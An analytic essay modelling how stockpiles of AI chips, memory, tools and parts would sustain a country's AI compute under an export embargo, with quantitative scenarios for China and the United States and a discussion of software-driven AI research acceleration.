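Take the memory for one Ascend 910C, which is 128 GB. At $15 per GB, a price that Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, it costs $1,920. Suppose that in a year it loses 29% of its value, the money tied up costs 8%, and storage and insurance cost 3%. Holding it for a year then costs 40% of the price, or about $770. Suppose also that every chip Huawei can't make for lack of memory costs it $10,000, which is half the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. The break-even chance of a cut-off is:

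$770 ÷ $10,000 ≈ 8%

If Huawei thinks there is a 5% chance of losing its supply within the year, the stockpile saves it $500 on average, less than the $770 it costs. If a leak raises the chance to 80%, the expected saving is $8,000, more than ten times the cost. A rule with a known starting date makes the decision even easier, because the cut-off is nearly certain and the buyer needs to store only what it can't buy later. Samsung's 7 million stacks in four weeks are what we would expect if buyers reasoned this way.

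The result depends most on how quickly the goods lose value. If memory prices stay flat, as they might in a shortage, holding the same memory costs only $210 a year and the break-even chance falls to about 2%.

The break-even chance also depends on how large the store already is. A second year's supply costs as much to hold as the first but may prevent a smaller loss. If Chinese memory could replace half of the imports by the second year, each extra set of stored memory would save $5,000 on average instead of $10,000, and the break-even chance would double to 15%. A government that values AI beyond the profit it brings companies would accept a higher cost, so it has a reason to subsidise storage.

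### Chips, parts or machines

These goods differ in how soon they are useful in an embargo and in what else they need:

| What the buyer stores | What it provides in an embargo | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Computing power at once | High price, quick loss of value |
| Logic dies and HBM | New chips until one of the two runs out | Tied to particular designs |
| Chipmaking tools | New chips every year while the tools work | Needs complete lines, staff, materials and servicing |
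| Spare parts | Longer life for tools already in use | Hard to predict which parts will fail |

A country that expects an embargo should buy finished AI chips early and, if it has the power and buildings, install them in data centers rather than store them. Installed chips do useful work, and only an estimated 2% to 10% a year fail permanently. Chips in a warehouse would lose value just as fast and earn nothing.

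Dies and memory are much cheaper to stockpile than finished chips. At $15 per GB, China's 13 million memory stacks cost about $3.1 billion, and the TSMC wafers cost another $0.5 billion. Together they were enough for roughly 1.1 million working chips, which would cost $22 billion at $20,000 each. The parts cost about a sixth of that, before packaging and the remaining components. Stockpiling parts also leaves the buyer dependent on a packaging plant, a small risk for China and a larger one for the United States.

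Tools are the only goods in the table that can add new chips year after year. They also lose value slowly, since a scanner that can print 7 nm-class chips today will still do so in five years. But SMIC's experience shows that surplus scanners are of little use without the machines for the other steps. Stored tools also need servicing once they are in use, and CNAS expects scanners to deteriorate quickly without it. An unused scanner has a fresh laser and a full set of parts, which a fab can use to keep other scanners running.

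Spare parts are probably the best value for a country that already has many tools, since even several years' worth would cost far less than one year's purchases of new machines. Parts that wear out on a schedule, such as laser chambers, are the safest to buy because fab operators know they will need them.

### When stockpiling brings an embargo forward

A large stockpile is hard to hide. Huawei's orders for base-station chips were so big that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. Toolmakers publish their sales by country every quarter.

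Buying ahead may lead supplier countries to restrict sales sooner. According to CSIS, the United States imposed its October 2022 controls without waiting for its allies partly because Chinese chipmakers, anticipating controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could. The Select Committee cites the surge in tool sales as a reason for banning immersion scanners from all of China.

Building a stockpile may itself raise the chance of a cut-off, which the simple decision rule treats as fixed. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $30 billion without a stockpile and $20 billion with one, and has a 10% chance of happening. The expected loss without a stockpile is $3 billion. If building one raises the chance to 15%, the expected loss is still $3 billion, and the country has also paid for storage.

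Stockpiling could also deter controls, because a supplier gains less by cutting off a country that has years of stock and may decide that the lost sales aren't worth it. The Chinese cases give more support to the idea that stockpiling prompts controls. But controls often had other causes, such as progress in Chinese chipmaking, and CXMT's buying did not quickly put it on the Entity List.

A buyer has little reason to hold back from stockpiling once controls look likely whatever it does. Chinese fabs are in that position with servicing and parts, because the MATCH Act has been public since March 2026 and would give them months more to buy even after it became law.

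## How long growth lasts when the buffers are combined

Photoresist may run out within six months, China's spare scanners might last five years, and half of a country's AI chips could still work after fourteen years. A simple model can combine these timescales because each buffer affects either the stock of working chips or the flow of new ones.

The model is the earlier stock-and-flow rule, with losses spread evenly over the year instead of falling at the end of it. S is the stock of chips in H100-equivalents, P is the number of new chips per year and δ is the loss rate:

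change in S per year = P − δS

### Chips without replacements

If a country can neither import nor make chips, P is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every year:

S(t) = S₀e^(−δt)

S₀ is the stock when the embargo begins, and t is the number of years since then. Two rates in the table, the 9% from Meta's Llama 3 run and the 30% in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, are probably too high for a normal fleet.

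| Loss rate (δ) | Left after two years | Left after five years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.09 | 84% | 64% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 55% | 22% | 5% |

At loss rates of up to 9% a year, a country that receives no chips still has at least 84% of its computing power after two years.

### Fabs that stop growing and then shrink

Domestic fabs add P chips a year. The stock grows as long as P is larger than δS, and if P never changes, the stock levels off at P/δ.

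Numbers close to China's show how long growth might last. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 40 million by the end of 2026, and China's 10% share would be 4 million. Without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would be expected to produce about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At a loss rate of 5%, China would lose 200,000 in the first year and gain 500,000, so its stock would grow by about 7%.

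The later years depend on how long the fabs keep up that output. If an embargo stops only chips and tools, output could stay at 500,000 a year. If it also stops servicing, the scanner fleet might shrink by 20% a year. China has about three times as many scanners as its AI chips need, so AI chip output could hold for five years before falling at the same rate. If the embargo also stops process materials and the fabs have six months of photoresist, output ends after six months.

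| The embargo covers | AI chip output | Stock peaks after | Size at peak | Stock after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and new tools | 500,000 a year | No peak | Approaches 10 million | 6.4 million |
| Also servicing | 500,000 a year for five years, then 20% less each year | 7.6 years | 5.6 million | 5.5 million |
| Also process materials | 500,000 a year for six months, then none | 6 months | 4.1 million | 2.6 million |

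In the second row, the stock keeps growing for more than two years after output starts to fall. It peaks at 5.6 million, when output has dropped to 280,000 a year, or 5% of the stock. It then declines slowly, returning to 4 million almost 19 years after the embargo began.

The difference between the last two rows comes almost entirely from whether China finds substitutes for the materials it can't store. If a domestic photoresist were ready after ten months and nothing else had run out, the fabs would lose four months of output, or about 170,000 H100-equivalents. China would be only slightly worse off than in the second row.

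The stock could keep growing for between six months and almost eight years, or longer if the fabs never decline. But it would grow much more slowly than before an embargo. A rise from 4 million to 5.6 million over 7.6 years averages about 4.5% a year, while the world's stock has been growing by 160% a year.

### Why stores shrink faster in a boom

Warehouse managers usually measure a store in months or years of present use. If use is growing, the store won't last that long. Suppose a country uses u units a year now and its use grows continuously at rate g. Over L years it uses:

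u × (e^(gL) − 1) / g

A store worth T years of present use holds u × T units. Setting the two equal gives the time the store lasts:

L = (1/g) × ln(1 + gT)

If use grows 2.5-fold a year, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. A one-year store then lasts 0.71 years, or 8.5 months. If use doubles every three months, g is about 2.77 and the same store lasts less than six months.

| Store, at the present rate of use | Use stays constant | Use grows 2.5-fold a year | Use doubles every three months |
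|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 5 years | 60 months | 23 months | 12 months |

Each extra year's worth of stockpile adds less time than the one before. To grow 2.5-fold a year, a country needs a stockpile worth 1.6 years of present use for one year of growth, 5.7 years for two, and 16 years for three.

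The formula applies only to goods whose use can grow. A fab that can't buy new tools can't process many more wafers, so a year's supply of neon lasts it about a year. The formula does apply to finished chips, logic dies and memory, because a country can install the chips and package the dies and memory as fast as it likes. China's stockpile of foreign HBM, for example, was enough for about 19 months of production at Huawei's 2025 rate. If output had grown from that rate at the pace Epoch AI expects between 2025 and 2026, and every chip had used foreign HBM, the stockpile would have lasted 13 months.

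A government can also ration a stockpile to make it last longer, as Huawei did with its phone processors, but growth then stops before the stockpile runs out.

### A leader that makes no chips

The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power but produces no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) domestically, so in an embargo it could finish new AI chips only until its HBM stockpile ran out. The model estimates how soon other countries would overtake a leader in this position.

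Let the world's stock be 1 when the embargo begins, so that the leader has 0.72 and everyone else has 0.28. Assume the world total would have grown 2.5-fold a year, that it still does, and that every new chip now goes to the other countries. After t years they have 2.5^t − 0.72, and they draw level when:

2.5^t − 0.72 = 0.72

t = ln 1.44 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.40 years

That is a little under five months. The leader hasn't lost anything by then, but the rest of the world has grown from 28 units to 72.

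Chip failures hardly affect this result. If the leader lost 30% of its stock a year, the others would catch up after about four months. Future growth in chip production doesn't matter much either. If chipmakers kept producing at today's rate, the others would still overtake the leader in less than six months. When a stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, production at the current rate adds 92% to it in twelve months.

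A much larger uncertainty is whether the other countries could make and install all those chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest. TSMC already has the masks for current designs and could physically keep printing them without American permission. But the other countries would have to maintain the chips' software and design the next generation themselves. American companies also make nearly half of the world's chipmaking equipment, so a complete break would slow the growth of fabs in Taiwan and South Korea.

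They would also need electricity and buildings. In January the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder. To match a leader that has 72% of 40 million, the others would have to install almost 18 million more in five months, which would take about 12 gigawatts at January's efficiency. Newer chips would need less, but this is still a lot of power to connect so quickly.

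The next table shows how long overtaking takes if other countries can make and install only some of the chips the world would otherwise have added.

| Share of the expected new chips that others make and install | Time until they overtake the leader |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 25% | 13 months |
| 10% | 22 months |
| 3% | 3 years |

The last row is close to what Huawei makes now. Its expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so probably 2% to 3% of the world's. The leader would have about three years if nobody else could build chips without its designs and Huawei's output grew as fast as the world total was expected to. If TSMC kept making existing designs for new customers, the time would be closer to those in the first two rows.

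The leader could also make some chips itself. If it made 10% of the world's new chips, it would stay ahead for almost six months, and if it made 25%, for about eight months. If it made half, the others would never catch up.

A stockpile equal to a year of the leader's chip purchases at the present rate would sustain the pre-embargo pace of growth for only 8.5 months, and the leader would be overtaken after ten months instead of five. It would require about 26 million H100-equivalents, more than Nvidia's entire output for 2026.

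The rest of the world is made up of separate rivals. A country with 10% of the world's computing power that received 30% of the new chips would need about 15 months to overtake the leader on its own. A leader might care more about this date than about the combined total for all other countries, unless those countries shared their chips.

But adding up rated computing power may overstate how useful old chips are. Epoch AI's index of how well the world's chips can run AI agents accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the leader also had 72% of this capacity and the others received all new chips, the others would together overtake it in about three months.

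### A country with a tenth of the world's chips

China would start further behind but with fabs that can make complete AI chips. To keep its 10% share while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, it would have to add 6 million H100-equivalents in the first year and replace the chips that failed. If its fabs added 500,000, they would supply about 8% of that.

The next table assumes that the other countries begin with 36 million H100-equivalents and that this stock grows 2.5-fold a year. It uses a loss rate of 5% and compares two levels of Chinese output. The higher level is close to what China could make if CXMT found the equipment to convert 30% of its existing memory lines to HBM.

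| Years after the cut-off | Stock with 500,000 new chips a year | Share of the world's stock | Stock with 1.2 million new chips a year | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 million | 10% | 4.0 million | 10% |
| 1 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 5.0 million | 5.2% |
| 2 | 4.6 million | 2.0% | 5.9 million | 2.6% |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 0.9% | 6.8 million | 1.2% |

If the country more than doubles its fab output, it has 40% more chips after three years. Its rivals, growing 2.5-fold a year, add 40% in a little over four months.

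Huawei's past growth may make this look too pessimistic, but that growth relied largely on foreign dies and memory, which a strict embargo would remove. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was producing 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in early 2024, or 180,000 a year. The forecast of 880,000 for 2026 implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year, not far below the world's rate.

The country could keep its largest training runs growing for a while by using more of its chips for them. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the country's whole stock could perform:

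4 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 operations

This is about 25 times as many as Grok 4 needed. If frontier runs grew fivefold a year, they would be that large by mid-2027, two years after Grok 4. From then on, the country couldn't match them even if it used every chip it had for three months. In practice it would fall behind sooner, because its chips differ in design and are spread across many sites. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

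### Growth on the same hardware

Better software lets the same chips do more. AI researchers call the combined result effective compute:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical computing power

If software efficiency grows at rate a, chips fail at rate δ, and the country gets no new chips, effective compute grows at rate a − δ. It keeps growing as long as software improves faster than chips fail. If 5% of chips fail each year, a software improvement of slightly more than 5% a year is enough.

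Estimates of software progress are far above 5%, though they depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These figures overstate software progress, because cheaper hardware and price competition also reduce costs.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) implies another estimate of how fast software efficiency has grown. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes better algorithms as multipliers on training compute. She estimates that for AI progress to become twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, these multipliers must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. This means that they previously supplied between half and two-thirds of all progress. If training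 compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds for frontier models, software efficiency must have grown at least fivefold a year too.

An embargoed country's effective compute would grow fast even under a more cautious assumption that software efficiency triples every year. With no new chips and a 5% loss rate, it would grow 2.85-fold a year. With *GATE*'s 30% loss rate, it would still grow 2.2-fold. In the example based on China, after three years the country has 21% more hardware and 27 times the software efficiency, and therefore 33 times as much effective compute.

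The embargoed country's rivals, however, also improve their software and add new chips. If everyone's software improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year for the rivals and 2.85-fold for the embargoed country, which gets no new chips. To keep pace, it would have to improve its software 7.9-fold a year.

Even a smaller software advantage would keep a leader with 72% of the world's chips ahead for longer. If its software efficiency doubled each year relative to everyone else's, the others would overtake it in effective compute after eight months instead of five. If its relative efficiency tripled each year, they would never overtake it.

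An advantage of that kind would be hard to keep secret. Davidson, in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, considers the spread of technology the strongest objection. His example is OpenAI's o1, which became much easier to reproduce after the company published a chart showing how its performance rose with the computing power it used to answer. Developers can also train their models on the output of a leader's AI. Copying would help an embargoed country that lags behind, since it could get software improvements without the chips needed to discover them, but it would hurt an embargoed leader, because others could copy its improvements.

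### Can AI improve itself without new chips?

Software might improve faster and faster if AI systems did the research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find further improvements. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) sets out this argument, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes this process as faster and harder to govern than one that has to wait for new chips and factories. An embargoed country could keep growing this way without imports.

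Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose software efficiency doubles r times whenever total research effort to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research they can do. When r is above 1, this extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With r at 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. With r at 0.8, each takes 19% longer, so progress slows.

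*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. An embargoed country would have almost no growth in these inputs. The paper describes a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the added income pays for more chips and data. An embargo would largely block this loop because the country could no longer buy foreign chips.

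In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a study for the research group GovAI, Karthik Tadepalli tried to estimate how likely the software loop is. In his model, AI progress can feed back into research in two ways: more capable AI can take over more kinds of research task, and more efficient AI can do more work on the tasks it has already taken over. For progress to speed up by itself, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other. With computing power and human labour fixed, this happened in 49% of his simulations. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough but efficiency is borderline, and that uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

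The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made research labour ten times as productive and research compute didn't change, software would improve about 3.5 times as fast. With ten times the compute as well, it would improve ten times as fast.

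The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much an embargo slows software progress. Suppose a rival's research compute grows 2.5-fold a year while an embargoed country's stays the same, and the two have equal research labour. The embargoed country's software improves 66% as fast as the rival's after one year, 44% after two and 29% after three. To make up for the missing chips, its research labour would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year relative to the rival's. That is especially difficult because AI researchers run on chips too, so each extra one leaves fewer chips for experiments.

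The country could instead take chips away from ordinary users and use them for research. By the same formula, doubling the share of chips used for research would raise software progress by 37%, but the country could double it only a few times before ordinary users had no chips left.

Some algorithms also improve efficiency mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in computing power, and would stop when that growth stopped. Davidson thinks this has little effect on estimates of a software loop, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes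 little in that time. But he calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

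This estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

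Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though no faster than before, so that last finding doesn't mean the company could have done the same on a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. He calculates that if Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because chips for experiments are separate from those for training.

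Cotra's and Greenblatt's figures together suggest that if an embargo cut off such a developer's supply of new training compute, but its software progress kept today's pace, it would still advance 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before the speed-up. That range assumes software supplied half to two-thirds of progress before the speed-up. If the developer's research compute also stopped growing, its software progress after a year would be only 66% of what it would otherwise have been. Overall progress would then be back to about its old rate, and would be slower still a year later. This assumes that the developer's research labour would grow just as fast without new chips.

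More capable AI could change that. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered a shortage of chips for experiments. METR also studied a company that could still buy chips.

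An embargoed leader would have its best chance of starting a software loop in the first few months, while it still had more chips than everyone else. A country that had 10% of the world's chips and was falling behind would have much less compute for experiments from the start, and would depend more on copying.

### Robots and factories

Improved software can run on every compatible chip a country has at almost no extra cost. But each robot needs either its own processor to interpret its camera images or a constant link to a data center that does this work, plus many simpler chips for its motors, sensors and batteries. Factories need similar chips in their machines and control systems.

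This affects Davidson's argument that AI and robots could turn output directly into more labour. If each robot needs new chips and fab output is capped, the number of robots grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling repeatedly. If each robot needed a tenth of an H100-equivalent, fabs that make 500,000 H100-equivalents a year could supply 5 million robots, but that would leave no chips for data centers. Even if every robot did the work of two people, the yearly addition would equal less than 2% of China's workforce of over 700 million.

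Better software would help with this too, because more efficient programs can run on smaller chips. Robot makers could also use processors from fabs that can't make chips for data centers. China has many such fabs, whereas the United States depends more on imports of simple chips. The number of robots would grow exponentially only if robots could also build new fabs and the machines inside them, including lithography scanners.

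Davidson's essay gives a related reason why isolation would hurt the United States. He expects AI to be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI could design a new robot, but a German factory might be the quickest place to build it. If an embargo also stopped trade in AI services, the United States would lose access to that factory even though its own data centers still worked.

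### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time in the example based on China. The starting case has 4 million H100-equivalents, fabs that add 500,000 a year for five years before their output falls by 20% a year, a loss rate of 5%, and rivals whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Change | Stock grows for | Share of the world's stock after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years | 0.9% |
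| Loss rate of 2% | 10.8 years | 0.9% |
| Loss rate of 10% | 5.6 years | 0.8% |
| Loss rate of 30% | No growth | 0.5% |
| Fabs add 250,000 a year | 5.7 years | 0.7% |
| Fabs add 1.2 million a year | 9.0 years | 1.2% |
| Starting stock of 3 million | 8.2 years | 0.7% |
| Starting stock of 6 million | 6.6 years | 1.2% |
| AI output holds for 1.6 years, then halves each year | 2.7 years | 0.8% |
| Fabs stop after six months | 6 months | 0.6% |
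| Rivals grow 1.5-fold a year | 7.6 years | 3.8% |
| Rivals grow 3.3-fold a year | 7.6 years | 0.4% |

How long the stock grows depends mostly on how long the fabs keep running. The loss rate matters less within the plausible range of 2% to 10%. Above 12.5%, failures exceed output from the first day, so the stock never grows. A defect in a whole generation of chips could keep failures above output for a year or more.

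A larger starting stock shortens the period of growth because more chips fail each year, although the country has more computing power throughout. The starting stock is uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's chips leave out smuggled ones (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

The country's share of the world's stock depends far more on its rivals' growth than on anything it does itself. Varying that growth from 1.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year changes the share after three years tenfold, while no other row in the table halves or doubles it, apart from rounding. Nobody can be sure where in that range growth will fall. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also finds that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since then. There are some signs of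 a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the embargoed country started in the lead, slower world growth would also delay the point at which others overtook it. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the others would take 11 months to catch up instead of five. At 3.3-fold a year, they would take less than four months.

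Software has the greatest influence on how much AI work a country can do in absolute terms. In the starting case, effective compute after three years is 4 times its original level if software efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, 33 times if it triples each year, and about 150 times if it grows fivefold. Stopping the fabs after six months has a smaller effect, reducing the 33 to 25 in the tripling case. The data that would narrow down the rate of software progress is mostly inside AI companies, and Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's public report.
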